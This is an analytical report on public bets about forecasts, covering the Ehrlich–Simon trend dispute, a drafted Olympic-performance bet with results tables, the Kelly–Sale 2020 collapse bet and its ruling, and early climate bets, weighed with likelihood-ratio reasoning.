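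When both sides expect the same result, even a lopsided score is weak evidence about which side is right. Suppose a follower of Ehrlich gave each trend a 92% chance of worsening, and a follower of Simon gave it 85%. These numbers are invented but reasonable for a list made up largely of rising gas levels and shrinking land per person. If the twelve decided bets were independent, eleven wins and one loss for Ehrlich would have a likelihood ratio of (0.92/0.85)¹¹ × (0.08/0.15), or about 1.27 in his favour. An observer who began with 50% confidence in Ehrlich's view should move to 56%.

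The real figure would probably be lower, because the trends were not independent. Five of them are amounts per person, so population growth shifts all five in Ehrlich's favor. Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide are greenhouse gases, so the temperature forecast depends partly on them.

### Where the analogy fails

Simon refused the bet, although at least five of the fifteen trends fell within terms he had set. He had invited bets on "some measure of air or water pollution", and trends 4 and 5 were air pollutants. He said he would bet on food output, and trend 8 was the output of the two most important food crops. His list of acceptable indicators included mortality and illness, so his objection to indirect measures could not apply to AIDS deaths (trend 13) or reproductive disorders (trend 14). He could have accepted those five and declined the rest.

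The other two reasons for the refusal also conflict with the challenge. If pollution rises before it falls, an optimist should not let a pessimist choose the country and the year. Carl Feynman (1997) made this point on a mailing list, in *Re: ECON: Simon vs Ehrlich*, and called Simon's offer "far too open". He wrote that an opponent could beat Simon just by choosing a small enough area and a problem caused as a by-product of something many people want. His example was air pollution in Brazil, where booming industry was making people richer.

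Government policy raises a different difficulty. Simon liked to cite cleaner American air and water as evidence of progress. Sabin (2013) replies in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that they became cleaner partly because people like Ehrlich had warned of the dangers and governments had then regulated. Environmentalists forced manufacturers to take lead out of petrol and paint, for example. If Simon counted improvements that governments had helped bring about, he could hardly exclude a trend because governments had helped make it worse.

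Sabin's point also suggests that the result of a bet on a trend alone doesn't show whether a warning was false or people heeded it. Someone who says that the air will become dangerous unless the government acts is making a conditional forecast. If the government acts and the air improves, the forecaster loses a plain bet on air quality, even though the warning may have been correct. Simon accepted that warnings about real trouble help, but he saw no evidence that false ones did any good.

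A third weakness is delay. Damage to a track can build up before it slows the runners, and the same may be true of damage to soil or the climate. Ehrlich had made this point about the metals bet with his joke about the man falling past the tenth floor. Someone who expected serious climate damage in the 2040s would still have expected people to live longer in 2004 than in 1994. If that person gave the increase an 85% chance and a follower of Simon gave it 98%, the actual rise in life expectancy favours Simon by a ratio of only 1.15, so his preferred bet would have been almost as uninformative as the list he refused.

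The best argument for indirect measures is that they can give an early sign of harm that direct measures will not record for decades. Their weakness is that the harm may never come, because people may adapt or the connection between the measure and the harm may be weaker than the pessimist believes. A ten-year bet on carbon dioxide can show that the gas is accumulating, but not how much worse off anyone will be.

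The friend of Ehrlich who wrote in Legal Planet after Ehrlich's death in March 2026 defends the second list on other grounds, arguing that most of it concerned public goods, such as clean air, which nobody can buy or sell individually. Simon relied on high prices to prompt people to end a shortage. No market price rises as the air runs out of room for carbon dioxide, so inventors get no such prompt, which is why economists have proposed taxes and tradable permits to create a price. The friend adds that anyone with lung disease from polluted air would dispute Simon's claim that such trends have little to do with welfare.

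The argument undermines the mechanism behind Simon's optimism, because success with metals gives little reason to expect the same with unpriced goods. It is a weaker objection to his preference for direct measures, because if dirty air kills people, the deaths will show up in the mortality figures he was willing to bet on, although perhaps not within ten years.

Collins also questions what "better" should be compared with. He accepts that performances at the next Olympics will probably improve, but a good track could improve them further. Similarly, he doubts that climate change and the loss of species will leave the average person in a developed country poorer in 2050 than in 2011, but he expects them to leave that person poorer than they could have been. No bet on a trend can test this, because nobody can observe the alternative world with less environmental damage.

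### Both men could have been right

Sabin wrote in the Bangor Daily News that the two lists did not contradict each other, because the environment could change in many of the ways Ehrlich predicted while society went on progressing as Simon argued. The evidence from 1994 to 2004 roughly fits this view. Most of the physical trends worsened, while people lived longer and ate more.

The disagreement was therefore about how conditions affect welfare. Ehrlich thought that worsening conditions would sooner or later reduce welfare, and Simon thought that people would find ways round them. Neither list tested this, because a test would have had to combine the two lists. The two sides could have bet, for instance, on whether death rates from lung disease would rise in the Asian countries where sulphur dioxide emissions rose most, compared with countries where emissions fell. Smoking and medical care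 would complicate the comparison, but a follower of Simon and a follower of Ehrlich would at least have had reason to give different forecasts.

Finding one good measure for the whole argument is harder. Sabin asked listeners of a political podcast what they would bet on, and most of the suggestions had problems. The cost of storm damage, for example, rises when people build expensive houses on the coast, so it doesn't measure only the harm from climate change. He most liked the share of disposable income that people spend on food or other essentials, because it is closely tied to everyday welfare and had declined fairly steadily in the United States for decades. He admitted that it leaves out the future risks that worry people about climate change.

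### Caplan on consent and moderation

Caplan disagrees with critics who have treated Simon's refusal as a failure of nerve, arguing that anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them. In Bet On It, he says a bet has force because both sides agreed beforehand that the measure counts. That agreement is why a loser looks ridiculous if he claims to have really won, and why someone who never accepted the measure has nothing to explain away.

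This rule is sound for most declined bets, and it is why the score of eleven to one counts against Simon less than it would have if he had signed. But it does not excuse him completely, because someone who publicly offers to bet on any trend of a certain kind has in a sense agreed to those bets in advance. Simon could object that cropland was not a trend in human welfare, but he could not reasonably say the same of deaths from AIDS.

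Simon could also have accepted the indicators and bargained over the odds. If both sides thought carbon dioxide had a 99% chance of rising, a fair bet would have required Ehrlich and Schneider to risk $990 to win $10. Few people would bother with such a bet, which would have made it obvious how little the two sides disagreed about that trend. On rice and wheat, they might have agreed on stakes closer to even, because Simon had more reason to expect harvests to keep up with population.

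Caplan also claims that the mere prospect of a bet makes people more reasonable. He said so on Econlib in 2008 and repeats it after rereading the list, in which he finds fifteen mild claims and none of Ehrlich's usual hyperbole. He calls betting a "truth serum" strong enough to make even notorious doomsayers temporarily reasonable.

The prospect of losing money affected which forecasts Ehrlich would stake $1,000 on, but there is little sign that it affected his beliefs or what he told the public. According to Sabin, Ehrlich wrote in a 1994 essay that 5.5 billion people clearly exceeded what the Earth could sustain, and that the best number was 1.5 to 2 billion. In a 2011 interview he said that society as we know it was going to collapse. Simon's wording changed from "every single measure" of welfare in 1995 to "almost every measure" in March 1996. Ehrlich's list may have had something to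 do with the change, though Simon did not say so.

Another, less flattering explanation for the mildness of the fifteen claims is that people who can bet on any trend at even stakes will make the most money from the trends they are surest about. Their opponents are often sure about those trends too, so choosing cautiously can remove the disagreement along with the exaggeration. One of Caplan's readers objected to calling anyone a winner or loser in a bet that Simon had turned down. He asked whether Caplan would lose anything by declining a bet from him that the sun would rise tomorrow.

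## Simon's Olympic prediction written out as a bet

With his Olympic analogy, Simon also predicted that average performances would improve from one Games to the next. A blog post, *Julian Simon* (2018), quotes him as adding that "this is for real". Officials time and measure performances to the hundredth of a second or the centimetre, so this should be one of the easiest trends to bet on.

Simon's prediction doesn't specify which Games he meant. When his *Skeptic* interview appeared in 1997, the next Olympics were the winter Games of 1998, and the next summer Games were Sydney 2000. The bet below compares Atlanta 1996 with Barcelona 1992, the summer Games on either side of the 1995 quarrel. It was written for this report, and neither Simon nor Ehrlich proposed it.

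### Choosing the terms

Many Olympic sports don't produce results that can be compared from one Games to the next. A boxer only has to beat an opponent, and a gymnast's score depends on the judges and their rulebook. The bet would therefore have to rely mainly on athletics and swimming, and some of their events are unsuitable too. Some marathon courses are hillier than others, and distance runners often race to win rather than to run a fast time. The winner of the men's 1,500 m in Barcelona finished in 3:40.12, more than 11 seconds slower than the world record another runner set a month later.

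The events also change between Games. Atlanta added a women's triple jump and replaced the women's 3,000 m with a 5,000 m, so the bet can only include events held at both Games.

"Average performances" could mean the winners' marks or those of everyone in the final. Heazlewood (2006), in *Prediction Versus Reality*, uses the average of the finalists because one exceptional athlete can be far ahead of everyone else. A winner's mark also depends on who competes. Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games*, notes that Maurice Greene and Michael Johnson, the expected stars of the men's 200 m in Sydney, both failed to qualify after minor injuries. In the men's 400 m, the winner was 0.01 seconds faster in Atlanta than in Barcelona, but the three medallists were on average 0.16 seconds slower. However, the finalists' average has to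 leave out any runner who pulls up injured, because that runner has no time. The draft uses winners because every event has one.

Bettors can't average seconds with metres, so the usual solution is to calculate a percentage change for each event, counting a shorter time or a longer jump as an improvement. But a 1% improvement is harder to achieve in some events than in others. Heazlewood cites estimates that male athletes improved by about 1% a decade in sprinting, 2–3% in jumping and 5% in swimming. The bettors must also decide whether to give equal weight to each event or to each sport.

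Wind can affect whether an event counts as having improved. The winning triple jump was 18.17 m in Barcelona, with a following wind above the legal limit, and 18.09 m in Atlanta, which is a decline if wind-aided marks count. If they don't, Atlanta was better, because the longest legal medal-winning jump in Barcelona was the runner-up's 17.60 m. Altitude matters less here because Atlanta is only about 300 metres higher than Barcelona, but it would matter for a bet involving Mexico City, where the thin air helps sprinters and hampers endurance athletes.

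The bet also needs a rule for equipment and timing. Officials timed sprints by hand before 1975, and *Performance-Enhancing Drugs and the Production of Season Best Performances* (Fisher and Seeborg, 2010) adds 0.24 seconds to those times to make them comparable with electronic ones. That is 2.4% of a ten-second race, more than any winning mark in the table below changed. Barcelona and Atlanta both used electronic timing, but no simple rule can remove the effect of gradual improvements in shoes or swimsuits.

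Finally, the bettors must decide how to handle doping, because officials sometimes take away medals years after a race. If the bettors ignore later disqualifications, they can settle at once, but they will count marks that athletes achieved by cheating. Waiting ten years would remove some of those marks, but not the ones from doping that nobody detected.

The terms might read, "The average percentage improvement in winning marks from Barcelona 1992 to Atlanta 1996 will be above zero. The events are the men's and women's 100 m, 400 m, long jump and high jump in athletics, and 50 m freestyle and 200 m individual medley in swimming. Each of the twelve events counts equally. The official results on the day after the closing ceremony decide the bet. Wind-aided marks count, and later disqualifications do not change the result. If the Games do not take place in 1996, both sides take their stakes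 back."

### The result

Heazlewood tested forecasts for later Games on the same eight athletics events. The medley uses all four swimming strokes, and the 50 m freestyle is the shortest race in the pool.

| Event | Barcelona winner | Atlanta winner | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 100 m | 9.96 s | 9.84 s | +1.20% |
| Women's 100 m | 10.82 s | 10.94 s | −1.11% |
| Men's 400 m | 43.50 s | 43.49 s | +0.02% |
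| Women's 400 m | 48.83 s | 48.25 s | +1.19% |
| Men's long jump | 8.67 m | 8.50 m | −1.96% |
| Women's long jump | 7.14 m | 7.12 m | −0.28% |
| Men's high jump | 2.34 m | 2.39 m | +2.14% |
| Women's high jump | 2.02 m | 2.05 m | +1.49% |
| Men's 50 m freestyle | 21.91 s | 22.13 s | −1.00% |
| Women's 50 m freestyle | 24.79 s | 24.87 s | −0.32% |
| Men's 200 m medley | 2:00.76 | 1:59.91 | +0.70% |
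| Women's 200 m medley | 2:11.65 | 2:13.93 | −1.73% |

If each event counts equally, the average improvement is 0.03% and Simon wins. On a ten-second sprint, that is three thousandths of a second, which is too small to show up in official times. If each sport counts equally, the average is −0.13% and Simon loses, because the eight athletics events improved by an average of 0.34% while the four swimming events got worse by an average of 0.59%.

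Both rules are defensible, since counting events equally treats every gold medal alike, and counting sports equally stops athletics from dominating just because more of its events are on the list. A third rule could divide each change by how fast that kind of event usually improves, using the rates Heazlewood cites. Simon would win under that rule, because a 1% loss in swimming would count for much less than a 1% gain in sprinting.

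Small changes to the list of events matter just as much. If the bettors had added the men's 200 m breaststroke, the women's 100 m and 200 m butterfly, and the women's 400 m medley, the average improvement across all sixteen events would have been −0.16%, even with each event counting equally. Three of those four winning times were slower in Atlanta. Using medallists instead of winners would have cut the improvement in the eight athletics events from 0.34% to 0.07%.

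Anyone drafting this bet now can look up the results first, so the twelve events don't test Simon's judgement. The full athletics programme provides a useful check on the choice of events. Of the 42 events held at both Games, the winning mark improved in 24 and got worse in 18, counting the wind-aided triple jump. It improved in 16 of the 24 men's events but only 8 of the 18 women's events, so two people who had agreed on everything except whether to count men or women could each have claimed to win.

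### How likely was a "yes"?

Radicchi studied how gold-medal marks change from one Games to the next. For each event he estimated a physical limit, the best mark anybody will ever achieve, and measured how much of the remaining gap each new winner closed. His best estimate of the limit for the men's 400 m is 41.62 seconds. The Barcelona time of 43.50 left a gap of 1.88 seconds.

On average, a new winner of the men's 400 m closes 6% of the gap, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Starting from Barcelona, that would mean an expected gain of 0.11 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.36 seconds. Radicchi found that the changes follow a normal distribution, so the chance of any improvement is about 62%. A bet on a single event is therefore little better than a coin toss, because the standard deviation is three times the expected gain.

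Averaging many events removes some of the luck. If the other eleven events in the draft behaved like the men's 400 m and were independent, the chance that the average would improve would be about 86%. But events share weather, a host city and a drug-testing regime, so their results are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of events, the chance falls to about 73%.

These estimates use a century of results, and the 1990s were an unusually poor decade for improvement. In *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement*, Berthelot, Tafflet and colleagues (2010) modelled the best performances in 70 athletics and swimming events over the modern Olympic era. They found that 64% of athletics events stopped improving after 1993, and that 47% of swimming events stagnated after 1990, before progress resumed in 2000. *The Development and Prediction of Athletic Performance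 in Freestyle Swimming* reports that in 1968, 1984 and 1996, results in the men's 1,500 m freestyle were slightly slower than at the previous Games.

Drugs may be part of the explanation. Fisher and Seeborg collected the ten best men's marks in six athletics events for every year from 1949 to 2007. They found that between 1962 and 1990, when many athletes took steroids and testing was weak, marks were usually better than the long-term trend. This was much less common after 1990. In the shot put, the typical top-ten throw was 18% longer in the steroid period than before it, but increased by only another 2.5% after 1990.

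Fisher and Seeborg's explanation assumes that training, coaching and equipment improve at a steady rate. If athletes were approaching a physical limit, progress would slow by itself. A straight trend line drawn through a curve that flattens out lies below the curve in the middle and above it at both ends, so diminishing returns could produce much the same pattern without drugs. The history of steroid use makes their explanation plausible, but the trend lines alone can't establish it.

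If better testing did slow the athletes down, then a "no" in Atlanta would have been partly good news. Fisher and Seeborg cite the 1996 Games as very clean because only two of about 2,000 tested athletes were positive for steroids. This is weak evidence, since they also report that the sprinter Ben Johnson used to pass two or three tests a year while taking several steroids. Someone who values honest competition might still call a slower final better, and comparing times can't show whether they are right.

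Observers would also have learned almost nothing about resources or population from the bet, because Ehrlich had no theory that environmental damage would slow sprinters within four years. Suppose a follower of Simon accepted the 86% estimate and a follower of Ehrlich said 80%. A "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 1.08, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 52% in favour of Simon's view.

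The right opponent would have been someone who thought that athletes had reached a plateau. If that person had put the chance of a "yes" at 50%, a "yes" would have favoured the believer in progress by 1.7 to 1, and a "no" would have favoured the opponent by 3.6 to 1. That would be a reasonable bet about sport, but a result that depends on how the bettors weight swimming shouldn't change anyone's mind much, whatever ratio they calculated beforehand.

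### Forecasts for 2000 and 2004

Predicting the size of an improvement is much harder than predicting its direction. Heazlewood and his colleagues fitted eleven kinds of curve to the finalists' average marks at past Games and chose the best fit for each event. Some of their long-range predictions were absurd, including that women would overtake men in the 100 m by 2060 and finish in zero seconds in 2429.

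Heazlewood's 2006 paper compared the short-range forecasts with the results from Sydney and Athens. Of the 16 athletics forecasts, covering eight events at each Games, 14 were too optimistic. Only the men's 100 m was faster than predicted. The equations predicted that the women's long jump finalists in Athens would average 7.39 m, but they averaged 6.92 m. In swimming, the forecasts for the shortest races were nearly exact, while those for longer races were 4.5–7% too fast.

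How well a curve fitted past results was a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecast. The high jump curves fitted best, explaining 94% of the past variation, yet the men's forecast for Athens was 14 centimetres too high, an error of 6%. The men's 100 m curve fitted worst, explaining 66%, but its forecast was off by only 1%.

Simon's kind of prediction, a bet on "better", would have won from Sydney to Athens, when the finalists' averages in the eight events improved by about 0.6%. The equations had implied an improvement of about 1.0%. A bet on an improvement of at least 0.8% would therefore have separated people who trusted the equations from people who expected slower progress, and the second group would have won. Both groups would have won a bet on "better", because both expected some progress.

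### The track affects the performances

Simon's analogy treats the condition of the track and the performance of the athletes as separate things to bet on, but they are hard to separate because the surface affects how fast people run. Before the sprint finals at the 2021 Tokyo Games were over, the company that made the track claimed that its bounciness made it 1–2% faster than other professional tracks.

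The claim had some basis. In *Tokyo Track revisited*, a post on a statistics blog, Price mentions that Harvard's runners improved by about 3% when the university replaced its cinder track with a specially tuned surface in the late 1970s. But manufacturers had spent the forty years since then designing fast surfaces, and Price doubted that a new one could add another 1–2%.

To check, Price calculated the average speeds of the first four finishers in the men's and women's 100 m, 200 m and 400 m at recent Olympics and World Championships. The Tokyo sprinters were only about 0.4% faster than the average for those competitions. The men were no faster, so the whole difference came from the women. Price thought it far-fetched to explain this by a track that happened to suit lighter runners.

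This is good evidence against the manufacturer's claim, but it doesn't measure the track's effect, because a fast surface and slow conditions could have cancelled out. Some of Price's readers pointed to the heat in Tokyo, the retirement of several leading sprinters and a new type of running shoe. Heat and a weaker field would have hidden the effect of a fast track, while better shoes would have had the same effect as one. Price accepted that sprinters might have been 1–2% slower without the new surface, but he wouldn't have bet on it.

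One reader suggested comparing each athlete's time in Tokyo with that athlete's recent times elsewhere, allowing for training and age. This would keep the retirements from skewing the comparison, since athletes are compared only with themselves. But it would not separate the effect of the track from the effects of the weather or of shoes that an athlete wore for the first time in Tokyo.

Even a small track effect could have decided the drafted bet. With each event counted equally, the average improvement was 0.03%, so a surface 0.4% faster or slower in Atlanta would have mattered more than everything else the athletes had done in four years, even though it would have affected only some of the twelve events. Swimming has the same problem. *Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* finds that the largest gains came at the Games of 1956, 1972 and 2008, coinciding with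 changes in technology, rules and training, including better pools and swimsuits.

Whether the bettors should correct for any of this depends on what they disagree about. Simon believed that human ingenuity makes life better, and a faster track is a product of ingenuity, so he could fairly have counted its effect as progress. Someone who doubts that the athletes themselves are improving would want to correct for that effect. Life expectancy raises the same question, since it can rise because people live more healthily or because hospitals get better at keeping sick people alive.

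Simon was right that a bet on the bounciness of the track would miss the point, even though an engineer could measure it precisely and settle the bet in an afternoon. Spectators care about performances, so those are a more relevant thing to bet on. But the bettors would still have to agree on which performances count, how to combine them, and how much of the result is due to the track.

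## Losers who rejected the result: the collapse bet and the climate bets

In 1995, the year of the quarrel over the fifteen trends, two other Americans, Kevin Kelly and Kirkpatrick Sale, bet $1,000 on whether civilisation would be close to collapse in 2020. The only numbers in their terms were the stake, the year and the count of disasters, whereas the Olympic bet would at least have been about times and distances. Kelly, the optimist, was executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. Sale, the pessimist, had a reputation for smashing computers with a sledgehammer and had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early 1800s.

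### How the bet came about

Sale argued in his book that societies and ecosystems could bear the harm from modern technology for only a few more decades. Kelly interviewed him for *Wired* and pressed him for a date. In CounterPunch's *2020*, Sale recalls that he had not thought about when the collapse would come. He "blurted out" 2020 because it reminded him of eye tests and seemed far away. He came up with three disasters just as quickly, and he now calls that first attempt "quickly contrived and very imperfect".

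Kelly pulled out a cheque made out to Bill Patrick, an editor who had worked on books by both men. According to Elon University, which keeps a database of predictions, he bet that in 2020 "we're not even close to the kind of disaster you describe". He defined that disaster as "a convergence of three disasters" and named all three. Sale then wrote a cheque too. Kelly called the bet easy money but said he really hoped he was right, and Sale said he hoped Kelly was right too.

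The interview therefore contains two versions of each disaster, one from Sale's description and one from Kelly's offer.

| Disaster | Sale's description | Kelly's wording of the bet | Patrick's ruling in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | The dollar, yen and mark become worthless, in a slump far worse than that of the 1930s | "global currency collapse" | Kelly |
| Social | The poorest fifth of society rebels, and poor nations rise up against rich ones | "significant warfare between rich and poor" | Toss-up, leaning to Sale |
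| Environmental | Ozone loss makes Australia unlivable, and new diseases do the same to Africa | "environmental disasters of some significant size" | Sale |

The gap is widest in the last row. A bad year of fires and floods could satisfy Kelly's wording, while Sale's examples required two continents to become unlivable. Sale had made his own version vaguer by adding that, at any rate, there would be environmental catastrophes on a significant scale. Kelly later remembered the third condition as stricter, describing it in an essay printed with *Wanna Bet?* by Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) as environmental problems that "render whole continents unlivable". If he had used those words in 1995, Sale could hardly have won that round.

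A literal reader could also have counted part of Sale's description as fulfilled without any collapse, because Germany had replaced the mark with the euro and by 2020 nobody could spend a mark in a German shop. Neither man tried to exploit this, but it shows how easily an example can go out of date in 25 years.

### A winner who could not have collected

Sale's acceptance of the bet doesn't show that he thought collapse more likely than not, even though the break-even probability at even stakes was nominally 50%. On the plainest reading, he could win only if the dollar had become nearly worthless, and then his $1,000 prize would have bought almost nothing. If a prize is worth nothing, the break-even probability is 100%, and the bet can't be profitable however confident the bettor is in the forecast.

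Sale saw this at the time. He reasoned that if he was right, nobody would be winning any bets in 2020, and if he was wrong, the dollar wouldn't be worth much by then anyway. He was partly right about inflation, since $1,000 in 2020 bought about as much as $590 had in 1995. Even so, the stake was a real sacrifice for him, because he had only about $1,000 in his account. Accepting the bet shows that he was willing to stand by his forecast in public, but not how probable he thought it was.

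Staking goods instead of money would have partly solved the problem. Kelly's 2002 essay mentions that in the early 1980s, just after an oil crisis, the theorist Frank Shu bet the astronomer George Djorgovski 100 gallons of petrol on the progress of cosmology. Shu lost and paid in wine of equal value. Petrol and wine stay useful when a currency fails, although a winner might struggle to collect either during a collapse.

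### Patrick's ruling

Patrick had agreed in 1995 to hold the cheques. He became the adjudicator only as the deadline approached, when Kelly realised that the win he had thought easy was "not so obvious". Patrick sent both men his decision on December 31, 2020. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints it in full. Patrick called himself an "originalist" who would work from the words on the page, and picked out "not even close" and "convergence" as the most important words.

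He scored the disasters like the rounds of a boxing match. He gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, rising seas, melting ice, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record. He found it hard to dispute that the world was at least "close to" a global environmental disaster.

Kelly won the economic part of the bet with little argument. Patrick did not consider unemployment a crisis, even in a pandemic. The Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000, and the leading currencies were stable.

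He found the conflict between rich and poor harder to judge. In Kelly's favour, incomes had risen greatly in China and India. In Sale's favour, he counted the anger of American blue-collar workers, the protests and riots over police abuses, and the possible role of economic unrest in terrorism and the wars that followed. He didn't think "the poor rising up in rebellion" described the world accurately, but he couldn't say the world was "nowhere close" either. He called the round a toss-up with an edge to Sale.

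Sale was therefore ahead in two rounds out of three, but Patrick ruled that he needed all three. Kelly had bet against a convergence, which Patrick compared to a trifecta, a racing bet that pays only if three horses finish as predicted. One of Sale's horses had won, one had finished neck and neck, and one was "way back in the pack". Kelly won, though Patrick called it a "squeaker".

### What "close" could mean

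Patrick applied the standard of "close" when he scored the rounds, but not when he decided the bet. Kelly had said that the world would not be *close* to a convergence, so Sale had to show only that the world had come close to all three disasters happening together, not that they had happened.

That can mean at least two things. One is that each of the three disasters has nearly happened. Kelly then wins on currency alone, because the dollar still bought 59% of what it had bought in 1995. The other is that two disasters out of three are close to a convergence of three, just as a lottery player with five numbers out of six says she came close. On that reading, Patrick's scores would have given Sale the $1,000 if Sale's slight edge on conflict counted as a win.

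"Close" can also refer to time. A dam with a spreading crack is close to failing even if everyone downstream is still dry. Sale saw the world this way, and Kelly, while defending his own side, conceded that civilisation "might be close" to its end. Kelly replied that an imminent collapse "is a different bet", because he and Sale had bet on the state of the world in 2020. Kelly's argument was stronger, since he had bet against "the kind of disaster you describe", and that wording suggests comparing the world in 2020 with what Sale had described.

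In *the two bets*, David Karpf, a historian of *Wired*, proposes a reading more generous to Sale. Sale expected the world to be worse in 2020 than in 1995, and Kelly expected it to be better, so the judge could have asked which way the world had moved. Karpf favours this reading because Kelly had badgered Sale into the bet and had said, "I'll bet on my optimism." Karpf thinks inequality, social instability and environmental disasters had all become worse.

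Karpf's question is closer to what the two men disagreed about, but they didn't bet on it, since the terms don't compare 2020 with 1995. It would also have been just as hard to settle. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek, 2021) argues that worldwide poverty and inequality had both fallen since 1995. Karpf and Rad Geek would have needed to agree on whose inequality counted before either could claim a win.

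Rad Geek thinks Sale lost all three rounds, and he calls Patrick's attempt at a split decision silly. More than 25 million people were living in Australia and over 1.3 billion in Africa, so neither was unlivable. That settles the matter if we judge the disasters by Sale's description, but Patrick's decision on the first round is easier to defend if we use Kelly's phrase "some significant size".

Kelly later admitted that "close" was a poor choice of word for a bet and "100% arbitrary". He said he would not have allowed it if they had written out the terms. By "not close" he had meant that nobody would doubt what they saw. The word also made the bet harder for him to win. If he had bet only that the three disasters would not happen, Sale would have had no case, because Sale had already written in CounterPunch that "the collapse hasn't come yet".

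Numerical thresholds would have helped more than a better adjective. The parties could have counted a currency as collapsed if it bought less than a tenth of what it had bought in 1995, and as close to collapse if it bought less than a third. Kelly suggests reading Sale's description to average citizens and asking whether it matches what they see. A pollster could do that, though the answers would depend partly on the public's mood.

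Even the end date was unclear. Sale had dated his cheque March 6, 2020, and described March 2020 as the date of the bet. Kelly's terms gave the date as "in the year 2020", and Patrick ruled on the last day of that year. The difference mattered because Kelly considered Covid-19 the strongest case for a global environmental disaster, and the World Health Organization had not yet called the outbreak a pandemic on March 6.

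### Sale's case

Before the deadline, Sale set out to write a book about how close his forecast had come to being right. He noted that the ten hottest years had all been between 2005 and 2019. He counted 65 countries fighting wars, 638 conflicts involving militias, armed drug gangs or terrorists, and 76 nations in "various stages of collapse". He also cited $247 trillion of global debt and a move from the dollar to gold. Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which he adds overfished oceans and species extinction, and concludes that an ecological collapse is "well underway if not yet quite complete".

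The temperature record is good evidence that the planet had warmed. The figures on conflict are weaker because Sale gives no matching count for 1995, so a reader can't tell whether the world had moved towards his forecast or away from it. Debt is indirect evidence. It may make a crash more likely, but the currencies had not crashed by 2020.

He could have defended himself better by conceding the bet and keeping most of his theory, since he had written "a few decades" in his book and made up the 2020 date under pressure. Kelly's 2002 essay includes a precedent. In 1600 the astronomer Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days. It took him five years, so he lost the bet, but his calculations were correct.

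The arithmetic supports this defence up to a point. Suppose a follower of Sale thought in 1995 that collapse was certain within 50 years and equally likely in each of them, while a follower of Kelly gave it a 1% chance by 2020. Survival to 2020 then favours Kelly's view by 0.99/0.50, or about 2 to 1. If the follower of Sale had instead given collapse a 90% chance by 2020, survival would favour Kelly's view by about 10 to 1. Setting a date that the forecaster doesn't believe in makes a bet easy to settle, but the result is weaker evidence about the forecaster's actual view.

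Sale disputed the ruling. "I cannot accept that I lost," he told the journalist Steven Levy, in a passage that Rad Geek quotes from *Wired*. He said the "clear trajectory of disasters" had brought the world much closer to his prediction. Kelly replied that this had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale "can only be classified as a cad".

In the defence he sent to Patrick before the ruling, Kelly had also offered double or nothing, staking $2,000 that the world would be nowhere near collapse in 2045. Sale did not accept. Ecosophia's *Not the Monthly Post*, which accepts that Sale lost, complains that people challenge only pessimists to such bets. It suggests that Sale should have asked Kelly to name the year in which fusion power and space colonies would arrive. That would have been a fair request, and Sale could have started with Kelly's forecasts for 2045, which included rare poverty and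 mostly renewable energy. But the complaint is not true in general, because the people warning of trouble issued the challenges in the climate bets below.

### What happened to the cheques

Patrick held two cheques but no money, so the stakes were not really in escrow. Karpf recalls that when he wrote about the bet for *Wired*'s 25th anniversary, Kelly said, "We should find him to make sure his check is still good." The account may be empty or closed when someone presents a cheque, and American banks do not have to honour an ordinary cheque more than six months after its date. Kelly's had presumably been out of date since the 1990s. Sale's was dated March 6, 2020, so it passed the limit that September, almost four months before Patrick ruled.

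According to Karpf, Sale took a year to admit defeat. He then agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, a charity for long-term thinking with which Kelly is closely involved. The sum was reportedly $2,000, twice his original stake. The promise of a new cheque suggests that nobody had cashed the old one. There is no clear public sign that the money arrived.

Kelly and Stewart Brand had started Long Bets years earlier, in 2002, but Kelly's own bet stayed with Patrick. The original rules of Long Bets address most of what went wrong with that bet. Bettors paid their stakes at the start, as charitable donations. The foundation invested the money for the life of the bet, helped the parties word the bet clearly, contacted them every year, and ruled on the outcome if they could not agree.

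### Hansen and Ellsaesser

The climate scientist James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, also made a bet with three conditions that all had to be met. In the summer of 1990 he offered to bet that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. According to Meadows, that year had to set temperature records for the land surface, the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who doubted the greenhouse warnings, accepted the bet for $100.

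Hansen won within six months, because 1990 set all three temperature records. Sale had also needed three out of three, but Hansen's three were temperatures, which a judge could look up. Ellsaesser wrote his cheque but said, "I think he lucked out. It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on."

He had a point about luck, because Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991 and its haze cooled the planet in 1992. If 1990 had fallen just short of one record, Hansen would have had little more than a year left to win. Meadows reports general agreement that one year proves nothing.

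But Ellsaesser's two sentences don't fit together well. Calling Hansen lucky implies that the record had been unlikely. If it was unlikely on Ellsaesser's view and more likely on Hansen's, it was evidence for Hansen's view. Suppose Hansen had a 75% chance of winning if the greenhouse view was right and a 25% chance if the sceptical view was right. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a sceptic who had thought Hansen's view 10% likely to be right should have moved to 25%. That sceptic would still think Hansen was probably wrong, but could not say that nothing had changed.

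Ellsaesser may have thought the record had a 40% chance whether or not greenhouse gases were warming the planet. If so, he was right to take an even bet against it, and losing gave him no reason to change his mind about warming. Nobody recorded his probabilities, so we can't tell whether he reasoned this way or simply refused to change his mind.

### Annan and the solar physicists

A later climate bet had larger stakes and depended less on luck. In 2005 James Annan, a British climate scientist working in Japan, bet $10,000 with Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, two solar physicists in Siberia who expected a weakening Sun to cool the planet. Annan would win if the average global surface temperature was higher in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003, according to American government data.

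Comparing two six-year averages reduced the effect of any single unusual year. The baseline helped the physicists a little because it included 1998, which was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The bet was also informative because the two theories implied opposite temperature trends. If a believer in greenhouse warming gave Annan a 95% chance of winning and a believer in solar cooling gave him 20%, his victory would favour the greenhouse view by nearly 5 to 1.

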